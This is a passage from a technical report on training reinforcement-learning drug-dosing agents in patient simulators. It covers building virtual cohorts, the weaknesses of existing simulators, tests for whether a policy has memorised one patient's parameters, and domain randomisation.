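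The simulator's program has access to all of these values, so a designer can easily give the agent information that a clinic would not have. Escandell-Montero, Chermisi and colleagues (2014) came close to doing this in *Optimization of anemia treatment in hemodialysis patients via reinforcement learning*. They used an anaemia simulator to train an agent to choose doses of darbepoetin, a drug that stimulates red blood cell production. The agent observed the patient's haemoglobin level, the change since the previous month, recent doses and a label for the patient's group.

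The researchers formed these groups by clustering patients on the simulator's own parameters. From the first dose, the agent therefore had information it would otherwise have had to infer from the patient's response. A clinic could assign a real patient to a group only after fitting the model to that patient's records, which is possible for someone with a long treatment history but not for a new patient.

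### Ways to build a virtual cohort

If nobody has fitted a population model, researchers can choose a range for each parameter and draw values independently and uniformly. *Latin hypercube sampling* spreads a small cohort more evenly over the ranges. For ten patients, it divides each range into ten equal slices and places one patient in each, shuffling the slices separately for each parameter. Ten ordinary random draws would leave about a third of the slices empty on average. Even coverage helps researchers find the parameter values at which a policy fails, but the ranges are still guesses, and standard Latin hypercube sampling adds no correlations between parameters.

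Drawing patients from a fitted population model gives a better estimate of how often a policy would fail, because common kinds of patients appear more often than rare ones. The model can also include correlations and covariates. Its estimates apply to the kind of patients who supplied the data, so a model fitted to stable adults may be wrong for children or people in intensive care. The log-normal distribution has no upper limit. With an $\omega$ of 0.3, the highest clearance in a cohort of 10,000 would usually be about three times the typical value, and it is often unknown whether real patients have clearances that high.

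Another approach is to fit the model to real patients one at a time and reuse their parameters. Each reused set describes a combination that fitted someone's data, so correlations come with it. Escandell-Montero and colleagues started this way, with records of 128 patients from three Italian dialysis centres, and then focused on the 69 men because results for women were very similar. To enlarge the cohort, they paired each man's parameter set $\theta_a$ with one of its ten nearest neighbours, $\theta_b$, chosen at random, and created a new patient between them:

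$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_a + u\,(\theta_b - \theta_a), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

They repeated this until they had 4,931 new patients, which brought the total to 5,000 with the original 69. Interpolating between neighbours keeps the combinations plausible as long as real patients also exist between them. It cannot produce anyone more extreme than the original men, and it probably leaves out any kind of patient who was missing from that group.

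The fitted parameters suggest how wide realistic ranges can be. Three of them varied continuously across all 128 patients, with standard deviations of 21%, 32% and 38% of their means. A uniform range of 10% on either side of the mean has a standard deviation of only 5.8%. Fitting errors probably cause part of the spread in the fitted values, but they are unlikely to account for a four- to sevenfold difference.

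Any of these methods can produce implausible patients, and researchers often remove them with a filter. Maurel and colleagues simulated 2,495 tacrolimus patients at random doses and kept the 1,219 whose average drug concentration at the first visit was between 3 and 25 ng/mL. Because concentration depends on both the patient and the dose, this filter removes a patient who eliminates the drug quickly if the dose is low, but may keep the same patient at a high dose. Among the patients kept, the logarithms of dose and maximum elimination rate had a correlation of 0.55, although the researchers had assigned the doses at random.

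In a test for memorisation, such a filter could remove the patients for whom a memorised dose fails. Suppose a researcher simulates the infusion patients at 50 mg/h and discards everyone who settles outside the window. With an $\omega$ of 0.3, this removes 46% of the cohort, and the stored rate works for every remaining patient. It is safer to reject a patient only if no reasonable dose gives a plausible response, and to report how many patients the filter removed.

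Escandell-Montero and colleagues filtered individual observations instead of whole patients. Random doses had pushed some haemoglobin levels above 20 g/dL, far beyond the target of 11 to 12. They discarded these observations, about 8% of the 150,000 they had simulated.

### What existing simulators offer

The full UVA/Padova simulator has 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The open version has ten of each. The simulator's equations are more detailed than those of the toy model at the start of the report. They describe glucose in the blood and tissues, the delayed action of insulin on the liver, and the passage of food through the stomach and gut.

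Because these patients are ready-made, researchers don't have to work out which parameter values belong together. But the simulator provides a fixed list of patients rather than a distribution, so researchers can't directly draw a thirty-first. Fitting a log-normal model to the list would be unreliable. The equations contain roughly 20 constants, and a covariance matrix for 20 parameters has 210 separate entries, far too many to estimate well from 30 patients, let alone from only the ten adults.

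Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built *DTR-Bench*, a benchmark for treatment policies, because they object that existing models generally give all patients the same parameters. This leaves open whether algorithms learn principles of treatment or "merely memorise patterns to achieve high rewards". The benchmark has four environments, which cover chemotherapy, chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy, sepsis and glucose control.

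Its software package, DTR-Gym, has five settings for each environment. Setting 1 has no parameter variation, noise or missing values. Setting 2 adds parameter variation, setting 3 adds moderate noise, setting 4 makes the noise large, and setting 5 also removes half of the measurements. Because setting 2 adds variation without noise, comparing it with setting 1 isolates the effect of differences between patients.

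In the glucose environment, parameter variation means using different patients from the UVA/Padova list. In the other three environments, parameters vary by 10%. Luo and colleagues describe them as random values within a defined range, so 10% is probably the maximum change in either direction, not a standard deviation. The tumour growth rate in the chemotherapy environment would then range from 1.35 to 1.65, around its default of 1.5. This range is narrow compared with the spread in the anaemia patients, but its effect depends on the equations. When growth compounds, a 10% higher rate turns a 20-fold increase into a 27-fold one over the same period.

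| Simulator | Differences between patients | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| UVA/Padova, open version | Ready-made parameter sets in three age groups | 30 |
| DTR-Bench, glucose | The same parameter sets | 30 |
| DTR-Bench, other environments | Constants vary by 10% | Unlimited |
| Anaemia | Fitted parameters and interpolations between them | 5,000, based on 69 men |
| Tacrolimus | Log-normal draws, one correlation, haematocrit and genotype | Unlimited |

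Of these, the tacrolimus simulator is closest to the standard pharmacometric model. It takes its typical values from a published population model, and its patients take one of two formulations, once or twice a day. It also includes a correlation of −0.70 between the volume of the central compartment (roughly the blood and the organs that exchange drug with it quickly) and the concentration at which elimination runs at half its maximum rate. Maurel and colleagues built it to test predictions of drug exposure, so anyone using it for reinforcement learning would have to add a reward and a schedule of dosing decisions.

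### Errors that every simulated patient shares

Varying the parameters changes the constants in a simulator's equations but not their form. If the form is wrong, it is wrong for every simulated patient, and a policy can overfit to that error just as it can overfit to a single clearance value shared by all patients.

How the body eliminates a drug is a good example. The infusion example assumes *linear elimination*, in which doubling the dose doubles the concentration. The tacrolimus simulator assumes *saturable elimination*, in which the enzymes that break down the drug have limited capacity:

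$$\text{elimination rate} = \frac{V_{\max}\, C}{K_m + C}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the maximum rate and $K_m$ is the concentration at which elimination reaches half of it. At a constant infusion rate $R$ below $V_{\max}$, the concentration settles at

$$C = \frac{K_m R}{V_{\max} - R}$$

If $K_m$ is 10 mg/L and the infusion runs at a third of $V_{\max}$, the patient's drug concentration settles at 5 mg/L. Doubling the infusion rate quadruples the concentration to 20 mg/L.

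The feedback rule from the infusion example worked for any clearance, but it never brings this patient to the target of 10 mg/L, even with accurate measurements. It doubles the rate after a reading of 5 mg/L and halves it again after the next reading of 20 mg/L, so the concentration alternates between 5 and 20 mg/L indefinitely. A designer who tested only on patients with linear elimination, even thousands of them, would never find this flaw. They would also have no reason to prefer the softer rule with $w = 0.5$, which gets very close to the target within a few adjustments.

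Maurel and colleagues measured how much error the wrong elimination equation can cause. They simulated patients with saturable elimination and estimated each patient's parameters with Bayesian estimation, a standard clinical method that combines a population model with a few blood samples. With the correct equation, the median error in predicted exposure was 7.8% at the patient's current dose and 9.9% at a new dose. With a linear equation, it was 8.7% at the current dose and 29.5% at the new one. The larger error would be hard to detect from accuracy at the current dose, but it is the one that matters for an agent that keeps changing the dose.

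These figures don't show that linear models of tacrolimus are this inaccurate for real people, because the simulator assumed saturable elimination, while the published model behind it is linear. Clinical data may not show whether elimination is saturable in real people, because doctors adjust doses to each patient's drug levels, which can make linear elimination look saturable.

Dose adjustment can also bias simulators that learn their equations from medical records. Maurel and colleagues imitated it by giving the higher of two doses mainly to simulated patients who eliminated the drug quickly. An existing neural-network model trained on these data learned a dose effect less than half the true size. In such a simulator, the dose would have the same weak effect on every patient, so an agent trained there would probably learn to change doses by too much.

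Other shared errors come from processes that a simulator holds constant or leaves out. In the anaemia simulator, every patient has stable inflammation and a constant supply of iron, and Escandell-Montero and colleagues acknowledge that real patients often do not. All 5,000 patients also eliminate darbepoetin with the same half-life of 25 hours. This uniformity may have little effect, since the agent chooses doses monthly and red blood cells live for 70 to 90 days in these patients.

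A shared error can be as simple as a missing term. Luo and colleagues list a death rate for immune cells among the constants of their chemotherapy environment, but their printed equation for immune cells omits it. This may be only a printing mistake. If the program also omits the term, varying all the constants by 10% would not correct the error.

Comparison with real patients can reveal such problems, though it rarely identifies the cause. Maurel and colleagues trained two neural networks on simulated patients. The networks had median errors of 13% and 15% when predicting the effect of a new dose in simulation, but about 32% when predicting exposure at the next visit of real transplant recipients. Further training on real patients reduced the errors to between 21% and 22%, only slightly better than the 23% from assuming that exposure would not change. The higher errors in real patients probably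 come partly from changes in haematocrit and other conditions between visits, and partly from differences between the simulator's equations and real patients.

Researchers can vary the equations as well as the constants. When $K_m$ is much larger than the drug concentration, the saturable formula behaves almost exactly like the linear one, so a cohort with a wide spread in $K_m$ contains both kinds of patient. Varying the equations protects a policy only against alternatives the designer thinks to include; for example, no patient in the anaemia simulator can develop iron deficiency if the simulator has no equation for it.

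## How to test whether a treatment policy has memorised its simulator

A policy can score highly in a simulator whose patients all share the same parameters either by repeating a memorised dose or by using a feedback rule that works. To tell these apart, researchers can run the trained policy on simulated patients it has never treated and examine how its doses depend on the measurements. Most of these tests need little computation because they require no further training.

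### Before training

Before training the policy, researchers define its intended patients as a distribution of parameter sets. If they wait until after training, they may choose a range in which the policy happens to work.

Researchers then draw patients from the distribution and divide them into training, validation and held-out groups. The agent learns on the training patients. The researchers use the validation patients to choose settings, such as the size of the network or when to stop training, and use the held-out patients only in the final test. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) follows this pattern for an agent that assigns doses in early safety trials. One set of simulated trials guides decisions during training, and the final test uses 5,000 new ones from the same distribution.

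The split between training and test patients has to come before any step that mixes patients. Escandell-Montero and colleagues enlarged their anaemia cohort by interpolating between 69 real men. A random split after that step would leave many test patients as blends of the same men as the training patients. It is safer to set some of the 69 men aside first and interpolate within each group.

The number of held-out patients limits what the test can detect. If a policy fails for a fraction $q$ of the patient distribution, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn patients include no failures is $(1-q)^n$. With 9 patients, a policy that fails for 28% of the distribution has a 5% chance of showing no failures. The chance is also 5% for a policy that fails for 9.5% of the distribution when tested on 30 patients, or for 1% when tested on 300.

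Finally, researchers need to repeat the training with several random seeds. If a stored rate and a feedback rule score equally well on the training patient, the seed could determine which one the policy learns.

### Running the test and reporting it

The policy's weights stay fixed during the test. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the name *zero-shot generalisation* to this condition, since the agent gets no practice on the test environments. A policy with memory may still use it to adapt within an episode, but the researchers should clear the memory between patients. They should also keep the reward the same, because if the target concentration changed along with the patients, a lower score could come from either change.

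The report should state how the policy picks its doses, because always taking the most probable action can give a very different score from sampling actions according to their probabilities, as Keshari found in the game Miner. It should also give the results for each seed, the average returns on training and held-out patients, and the generalisation gap between those averages.

Averages can hide very bad outcomes. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested sepsis policies on simulators of 70 held-out patients. One measure was the share of time that a patient's blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, was below a safety limit of 4 mmol/L. For one policy trained in a simulator fitted to pooled patient data, the mean was 89%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across patients. Since no patient can exceed 100%, at least six of the 70 must have had unsafe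 lactate for half the time or more. Listing the worst patients, or averaging the worst tenth, would reveal such failures.

Patients within the training range and patients beyond it also need separate scores. *CARL* (2021), a benchmark library that varies the constants of standard tasks, found that agents did well on new test cases from the training distribution but failed outside it. An average over both groups would depend heavily on how many of each the researchers included. A patient can also be unusual only because ordinary values are combined in a rare way, such as a clearance and a volume that seldom occur together.

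### A test with five patients

In the infusion example, the agent trained on a patient with a clearance of 5 L/h, and the target is 10 mg/L, with 8 to 12.5 acceptable. The test adds four patients: two whose clearance is within 10% of the training patient's, one with half that patient's clearance and one with double. The table compares, at steady state, the stored rate of 50 mg/h with the earlier memoryless rule, $R = 50 + 20 \times (10 - C)$.

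| Clearance (L/h) | Correct rate (mg/h) | Stored rate: concentration (mg/L) | Memoryless rule: rate (mg/h) | Memoryless rule: concentration (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25 | 20.0 | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| 4.5 | 45 | 11.1 | 45.9 | 10.2 |
| 5 (training) | 50 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 5.5 | 55 | 9.1 | 53.9 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.0 | 83.3 | 8.3 |

If the reward is minus the squared distance from the target, both policies score 0 on the training patient. The stored rate averages −1.0 on the two similar patients and keeps both in the window, but it averages −62.5 on the two distant patients and leaves both outside. The memoryless rule averages −2.0 on the distant patients and keeps both inside.

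In the log-normal cohort with a spread of 0.3, only about 2% of patients have a clearance of at most half or at least double the typical value. The five-patient test can show how a policy fails, but because such distant patients are rare, estimating how often it fails requires a cohort drawn from the stated distribution.

### Scores relative to the best achievable

A small gap does not prove that a policy is good, because a policy that performs poorly on all patients can also have one. Kwon and colleagues tested eight algorithms, and the policies from one of them kept glucose in the target range only 37% of the time on the training patients and 39% on unseen ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. They recommend looking mainly at test performance and using the gap as a supplement, for example to choose between methods with similar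 test scores.

A large gap is ambiguous too, because the held-out patients may be harder to treat. Suppose the pump in the five-patient example can deliver at most 80 mg/h. The patient with a clearance of 10 L/h can then reach 8 mg/L at best, for a score of −4. The stored rate scores −25 on this patient, so 4 of the 25 points lost are unavoidable and the other 21 come from the policy.

Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, call the avoidable part the *optimality gap*. In the notation used here, it is

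$$\text{optimality gap} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\,[\,J^*(\theta) - J(\pi,\theta)\,]$$

$J^*(\theta)$ is again the best achievable return, which is easy to calculate in the infusion example but unknown in most simulators. Benjamins and colleagues suggest training a separate specialist agent on each parameter set and using its return as an estimate. They warn that a specialist may not reach the best achievable return, which would make the estimated gap too small, and that the estimate also depends on how many parameter sets have specialists.

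An optimality gap measures how much better a policy could be, but it does not identify the cause. In a cart-pole experiment with 64 pole lengths, one general agent trained on all the lengths and 64 specialists trained on one each. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed about 40% fewer episodes. It cannot have memorised a single pole, because it had trained on every pole in the test. Missing information about the pole is also an unlikely explanation if, as Doshi-Velez and Konidaris found, the best cart-pole policy hardly depends on the pole. The general agent probably had trouble learning from so many poles at once.

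Specialists can be imperfect references in medicine as well. Wang and colleagues trained a specialist policy on each held-out patient's own simulator and compared it, on that simulator, with a policy trained on pooled data. With fixed treatment intervals, the specialist achieved a lower final organ failure score in 91% of the 70 patients, but did no better than the pooled policy in the other six. Training several specialists per patient and keeping the best would give a stronger reference.

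When a simulator has a mathematical solution, researchers can calculate the reference instead. Kidane and colleagues did this for the average patient in their chemotherapy study, and the calculated plan reduced the tumour by 87.7%. One of their agents achieved a reduction of 89.1% in the same patient. They suggest that its policy benefits from reacting to the tumour's state within the simulation, but do not claim that it beats the true optimum. The same agent averaged 84.1% over 100 varied patients. Without a calculated plan for each of the 100, researchers cannot tell how much of this 5-point drop comes from harder patients. The comparison was probably feasible, since such plans often take only seconds per patient to calculate, though the calculation can fail to converge.

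Specialists and calculated plans also suit the patient's constants from the first dose, an advantage no policy can have with a new patient. A policy that has to infer those constants loses some reward, about 1 point in the infusion example.

### Replaying the training patient's doses

A replay test can show how a policy arrives at its doses, which its scores alone cannot. The tester records the doses that the policy gives its training patient, gives the same sequence to the other patients, and compares the results with those of the live policy. The stored rate has an average score of −25.4 over the five patients, whether replayed or live. The memoryless rule also settles at 50 mg/h on the training patient, so its replay scores −25.4 as well, but the live rule scores −0.8 because it reacts to each patient.

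The live run and the replay need the same meals and other disturbances as the recording. Otherwise, a policy that has learned to respond to meals with only one patient's constants will outperform the replay because the recorded doses came at the wrong times. With identical meals, the recorded doses already allow for them, and most of the remaining difference between the live run and the replay comes from the change of patient.

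Random events can make a replay of recorded doses diverge from the original run, even on the patient who supplied the recording. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) calls recorded data *open-loop consistent* if replaying the actions from the same state leads to nearly the same distribution of later states. Researchers can check for this by replaying the doses several times on the training patient, and then compare the variation between those replays with the differences on new patients.

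Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, ran a replay test on a physical machine in which an agent rotated a cylinder in flowing water to raise or lower the drag on it. The live policies raised drag by 25.5% and lowered it by 32.4%, while replays of their recorded actions raised it by 23.2% and lowered it by 32.1%. Feedback added little to the average result, even though the flow is chaotic. They caution that similar averages under matched conditions do not prove that feedback plays no part while the policy runs. For a dosing policy, a replay on the training patient leaves the same doubt, and only replays on other patients show whether the policy adjusts usefully to differences between them.

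A live policy can also do worse than its replay when its responses to measurements make the treatment worse. In the patient with saturable elimination, the feedback rule makes the concentration alternate between 5 and 20 mg/L, for an average score of −62.5. If the pump kept its initial rate, the concentration would stay at 5 mg/L and the score would be −25.

Replay uses the training patient's schedule, which may suit the test patients poorly. A stricter test compares the policy with the fixed schedule that scores best on average across all the test patients. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents algorithms that learn such fixed sequences, which is a simpler problem than learning a feedback policy. In the five-patient example, the best single rate is 37.8 mg/h, with an average score of −16.6. An agent could therefore improve on the stored rate's −25.4 without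 using any measurements, but it can achieve an average steady-state score above −16.6 only by giving different patients different doses.

### Hiding or shuffling the measurements

Another test is to keep the simulated patient the same and change the readings the policy receives. Researchers can replace every reading with a typical value, shuffle the readings in time, or substitute readings from another patient. If the doses stay the same, the policy is not using the readings.

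Substitution gives the clearest result in the infusion example. At 50 mg/h, the patient with a clearance of 10 L/h has a reading of 5 mg/L. If this reading replaces the training patient's own, the stored rate does not change, but the feedback rule doubles its rate to 100 mg/h, which raises the training patient's concentration to 20 mg/L.

The replacement values need to be plausible. A reading of zero would make the feedback rule divide by zero, and a neural network may respond strangely to values absent from its training data. Researchers would learn little from either failure about how the policy uses ordinary readings. They also have to replace every input that depends on the patient's response. If they replace the current glucose reading but leave in its recent trend, the policy still has some of the information.

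If a policy has memory, the test result can depend on when the readings are hidden. *Lights out* (2023) describes agents designed to keep acting while temporarily blind by estimating how the situation develops after the last observation. A dosing policy with a similar ability could identify a patient's clearance in the first few hours and then manage without readings for some time. Hiding the readings from the start prevents this.

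Some tasks need little feedback, so a policy can score well with hidden measurements without having memorised its simulator. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) tested policies on simulated running and walking, which consist of repeated movements. A trained policy chose the first 15 actions, then a model predicted each later action from the previous ones, without observing the simulated body. Even a model based on a file-compression program did well. For a dosing policy, the score with hidden readings is therefore more useful when the test patients need clearly different doses.

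Adding noise to the readings is a milder version of the test, but it can be uninformative if the agent's scores are already low. In the control experiments by Zhang and colleagues, cart-pole agents that learned from images averaged only about 20 points, compared with 90 to 146 for agents that received positions and speeds. Noise hardly changed the image-based agents' scores because they had little room to fall.

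Training a second agent without measurements tests whether an agent can find a good policy without them, so it is not a substitute for hiding the readings from a finished policy. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021) compares its main agent on a set of robot tasks with one that chooses its type of movement from the time step alone but otherwise works the same way. In Terpin and D'Andrea's results, observing the flow was necessary for finding the actions that raise drag but mostly unnecessary for carrying them out. Agents trained without observing the flow still learned to lower drag by 31.4%, but none learned to raise it effectively, although replayed actions can raise it by 23.2%.

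Hiding measurements from a policy can show that it depends on them, but not that it uses them to adapt to the patient. For example, the injection of $50 \times (10 - C_0)$ mg described earlier depends on the starting concentration $C_0$, but the factor of 50 is the training patient's volume in litres and stays the same for every patient.

### Changing one parameter at a time

Researchers can detect this kind of stored constant by changing one parameter and checking whether the dose changes as pharmacology requires. In the infusion example, the correct rate rises by 10 mg/h for each additional L/h of clearance, while the stored rate does not change. The memoryless rule raises the rate from 27.8 to 83.3 mg/h as clearance rises from 2.5 to 10 L/h. This is an average increase of 7.4 mg/h per L/h, so the rule adapts in the right direction but too little.

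For other drugs, percentages are often easier to compare than slopes. In the toy insulin model, a patient who is twice as sensitive to insulin needs half the infusion, and a patient with twice the clearance needs double. If neither change affects a policy's dose, the policy is probably using constants stored from its training patient.

The test should vary a parameter that should not affect the final infusion rate, such as the patient's volume of distribution. If a policy settles at a higher rate in patients with larger volumes, it is reacting to a slow response as if it were a high clearance.

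A policy can also adapt to a changed parameter only after it has data on the patient's response, so the second injection is the one to examine. Suppose the training patient's volume is 50 litres and the new patient's is 100. Both start at 4 mg/L, so a policy cannot yet distinguish them, and the formula above gives each an injection of 300 mg. This raises the training patient to 10 mg/L but the new patient to only 7 mg/L. A policy that adapts can use this response to estimate the volume as 100 litres and inject another 300 mg. A policy that still uses the stored volume injects 150 mg, which leaves the new patient at 8.5 mg/L.

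If the policy observes weight or kidney function, researchers should hold these fixed and vary only the hidden part of clearance. Otherwise, the policy may change the dose based on the patient's weight rather than the patient's response.

A slope slightly below the textbook value can be correct. With a spread of 0.3 between patients and a 10% measurement error, the best weight on a single reading was 0.9. A policy using this weight would give the patient with a clearance of 10 L/h about 93 mg/h on average, rather than 100 mg/h.

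It is hard to predict which parameters matter in a complicated simulator. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on a standard pendulum and then varied its constants one at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times their usual values. The limits on the starting angle and starting speed barely affected the agent's results, but gravity, length and maximum speed had a large effect. Results were poor when the maximum speed was below about 0.7 times its usual value and much better above that, a threshold that a test at a single altered value could miss.

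### Training on more patients

The test that needs the most computation repeats the whole training with 1, 3, 10, 30 and more patients, keeping the total number of training steps and the held-out patients the same. If the agent has been memorising, its score on held-out patients should rise as the number of training patients grows, just as CoinRun scores on unseen levels rose with more training levels. Its training score may fall.

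The test needs several training sets of each size, because the choice of patients matters most when there are few. In the infusion cohort with a spread of 0.3, the stored rate of a patient with exactly typical clearance scores −10.5 on average on new patients. The expected score falls to −24.5 if the training patient is picked at random from the cohort, since that patient may be unusual too. A study that trains on one "average" patient therefore makes memorisation look less harmful than it would be with a random one.

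An agent can close the gap between its training and testing scores without learning to adapt. With unlimited training patients, an agent that can only choose one fixed rate would settle on about 44 mg/h and score −8.6 in both training and testing. The feedback rule scores about −1 on the same patients, even with a 10% measurement error. If the scores level off well below the best achievable, the agent may lack memory or a necessary measurement, and adding patients will not help.

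### Faults that spoil the test

Tests may most often miss memorisation because they vary the patients too little. Changes of 10% in clearance, for example, were too small to reveal that the policy had memorised the clearance rate. Kidane and colleagues varied tumour growth and drug sensitivity by at most 10% in either direction. Their policies may also work for patients who differ more, but tests on this cohort cannot establish that.

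Scaling all the parameters together can hide memorisation even when the changes are large. In the toy insulin model, doubling both insulin sensitivity and clearance leaves the steady glucose level unchanged, so a memorised infusion rate still works. Giving each parameter its own random change, with realistic correlations between them, produces some patients in whom the changes do not cancel.

Different episode lengths for training and test patients also distort the gap. Suppose the training patient in the infusion example has a volume of 50 litres and starts with no drug in the blood. At 50 mg/h, the concentration takes about 16 hours to reach the window, so the same policy keeps the same patient in the window for 33% of a one-day episode and 90% of a seven-day episode. Kwon and colleagues trained on one-day episodes and evaluated over seven days, which is a reasonable way to check long-term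 stability. But measuring the effect of new patients requires running the training patient for seven days too.

Results from one training seed apply only to the policy it produced, however many patients that policy treats. Kidane and colleagues tested one policy from each of two algorithms on 100 patients and found a statistically significant difference in tumour reduction (p = 0.0078). Because the sample consists of patients rather than training runs, this is evidence only of a difference between those two policies, and another training run of either algorithm might reverse it. Wang and colleagues also used one seed per policy, which they state next to their results.

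Tuning on the test patients makes a policy look better than it is. Suppose researchers try 20 settings that are equally good, and chance alone gives their test scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points too high on average. Held-out patients become validation patients once researchers use them to make a choice, so the final test needs new ones. A population model can generate new patients in seconds, but a study that has already used all 30 patients in the open UVA/Padova simulator has none left.

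## Training methods that make policies adapt to the patient

The most direct way to stop an agent from storing one patient's constants is to give it a different patient in every episode. Roboticists call this *domain randomisation*. For a dosing agent it works as follows:

1. Draw a parameter set $\theta$ from the distribution $D$, for example with the log-normal model.
2. Treat this patient for one episode with the current policy, keeping $\theta$ fixed throughout.
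3. Adjust the policy's weights to raise the return.
4. Discard the patient and go back to step 1.

The learning algorithm stays the same, but it maximises the average return over all patients instead of the return on one. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method to keep racing drones from memorising control sequences. It varies thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10%, mass by up to 5%, and the starting position. These ranges may suit drones of one design but are narrow for patients.

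*On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) notes that older methods trained on a set of parameter values chosen at the outset, while domain randomisation usually draws new values for each episode. An agent can memorise a small fixed set, as the CoinRun agents did with their levels, but a simulator can supply as many new patients as training needs. Training on many patients doesn't guarantee that their parameters vary, however. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), each policy trains for 2,000 rounds with 512 new virtual patients per round, or just over a million in total, but the random factors change only the patients' initial cell numbers, while the competition and growth parameters stay at their nominal values.

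### Why a policy without memory compromises

Suppose half of the training patients in the infusion example have a clearance of 5 L/h and half have 10 L/h. The target is still 10 mg/L, the score is minus the squared difference between the concentration and the target, and the pump changes its rate only after the concentration has settled. The policy observes only the latest concentration, which is zero in every patient before treatment, so all patients get the same initial infusion rate.

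| First rate (mg/h) | Concentration at clearance 5 (mg/L) | Concentration at clearance 10 (mg/L) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 | −12.5 |
| 60 | 12 | 6 | −10.0 |
| 75 | 15 | 7.5 | −15.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | −50.0 |

The best first rate is 60 mg/h, although one group needs 50 and the other needs 100. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes the same effect in general terms. Many agents learn to estimate the future return from each action. When the parameters vary, this estimate becomes an average over all the parameter values, and the agent picks the action with the best average.

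At the second decision, the readings are 12 and 6 mg/L. The policy can learn to respond with 50 and 100 mg/h, which brings both groups to 10 mg/L. Because the readings are then the same again, both groups must get the same rate. If that rate is the compromise of 60 mg/h, the concentrations return to 12 and 6 mg/L, and the cycle repeats. The policy can avoid the cycle by leaving the high-clearance group slightly below the target, so that the two readings stay different. The earlier memoryless rule did this when it left such a patient at 8.3 mg/L. Noisier measurements require a larger difference between the two readings.

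A policy that stores its first rate has to use a compromise rate only once. It can divide that first rate, 60, by the reading to get the patient's clearance, either 5 or 10 L/h, and give the correct rate from then on.

Widening the distribution makes the compromise more cautious. If log clearance has standard deviation $\sigma$ around a typical value of 5 L/h, the best single rate is

$$R = 50\,e^{-1.5\sigma^2}$$

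This gives the earlier figure of about 44 mg/h for a $\sigma$ of 0.3, and 34 mg/h for a $\sigma$ of 0.5. The rate falls as $\sigma$ rises because squared error most heavily penalises the very high concentrations in patients who eliminate the drug slowly. At 34 mg/h the typical patient settles at 6.9 mg/L, below the window of 8 to 12.5 mg/L. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off in engineering, where a wider distribution covers larger errors in the model but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative.

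### How memory identifies the patient

With noisy measurements, one reading gives only a rough estimate of clearance, and later readings improve it. If the errors are independent and the clearance doesn't change, the remaining uncertainty after $n$ steady-state readings is

$$\sigma_n = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_\eta^2} + \frac{n}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $\sigma_\eta$ is again the spread between patients and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the measurement error. With a spread of 0.3 and an error of 0.1, the uncertainty falls from 30% before treatment to about 9% after one reading and 5% after four. In a patient whose clearance drifts, old readings lose their value and the policy has to discount them.

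A policy can learn this calculation during training if it is a *recurrent network*, which carries a set of numbers from one decision to the next and updates them after each observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* uses a common type, the gated recurrent unit. When patients vary, a network that uses these numbers to tell them apart earns a higher return, so training favours it.

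The network needs both past doses and past readings as input, and episodes have to be long enough for the agent to benefit from what it infers about the patient. Training may still fail, as it often did for the agents with memory in Packer and colleagues' benchmark.

*Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) proposes preparing several expert policies for different parameter values and switching between them during operation when a single policy would have to cover very different systems. For dosing, one expert could treat patients who eliminate the drug slowly and another those who eliminate it quickly, but choosing between them would still require the patient's response.

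### CelluDose: varied cell populations

Engelhardt (2019), in *Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution*, trained an early dosing agent on varied conditions. Her system, CelluDose, controls antibiotic doses for a simulated bacterial infection in which drug resistance can appear during treatment. The infection contains up to four types of cell. Type $i$ grows at the rate

$$g_i = \frac{\beta_i}{1 + I/\rho_i} - \delta_i$$

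where $I$ is the drug concentration, $\beta_i$ the birth rate without the drug, $\delta_i$ the death rate and $\rho_i$ the type's resistance. A dose that eliminates the most common type may leave the resistant types free to multiply.

Each episode began with between one and ten million cells per millilitre, almost all of the most susceptible type. Resistant mutants could then appear at random. The agent chose a dose every four hours for up to seven days and earned a reward for eliminating every cell with as little drug as possible. Engelhardt allowed mutations in only 30% of training episodes. This worked better than allowing rarer mutations in every episode, possibly because the episodes without mutations made it clear which dose was best when no mutants appeared.

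According to Engelhardt, the trained policies always suppressed the infection, and they continued to work when she changed the mutation rate, which she had kept fixed during training. This is evidence that feedback was useful, but the agent had an easier task than a typical dosing agent. It observed the number of cells of each type at every decision, so it did not need memory to detect resistant cells. The resistance of each type also stayed the same in all episodes, so the agent could safely store the $\rho_i$ values in its weights. Mainly the state of the infection varied. To use such a policy, a clinic would need tests sensitive enough to detect small resistant populations, and would have to assign any new mutant to one of the known types.

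### Warfarin: one reading against the full history

Warfarin slows blood clotting. Doctors monitor its effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), which compares a patient's clotting time with a reference and rises as clotting slows. If the INR is too high, the patient may bleed. *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* (Augustin, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) compared three dosing methods on the same 1,000 simulated patients. Each patient took warfarin daily for 19 days, with a target INR of 2.5.

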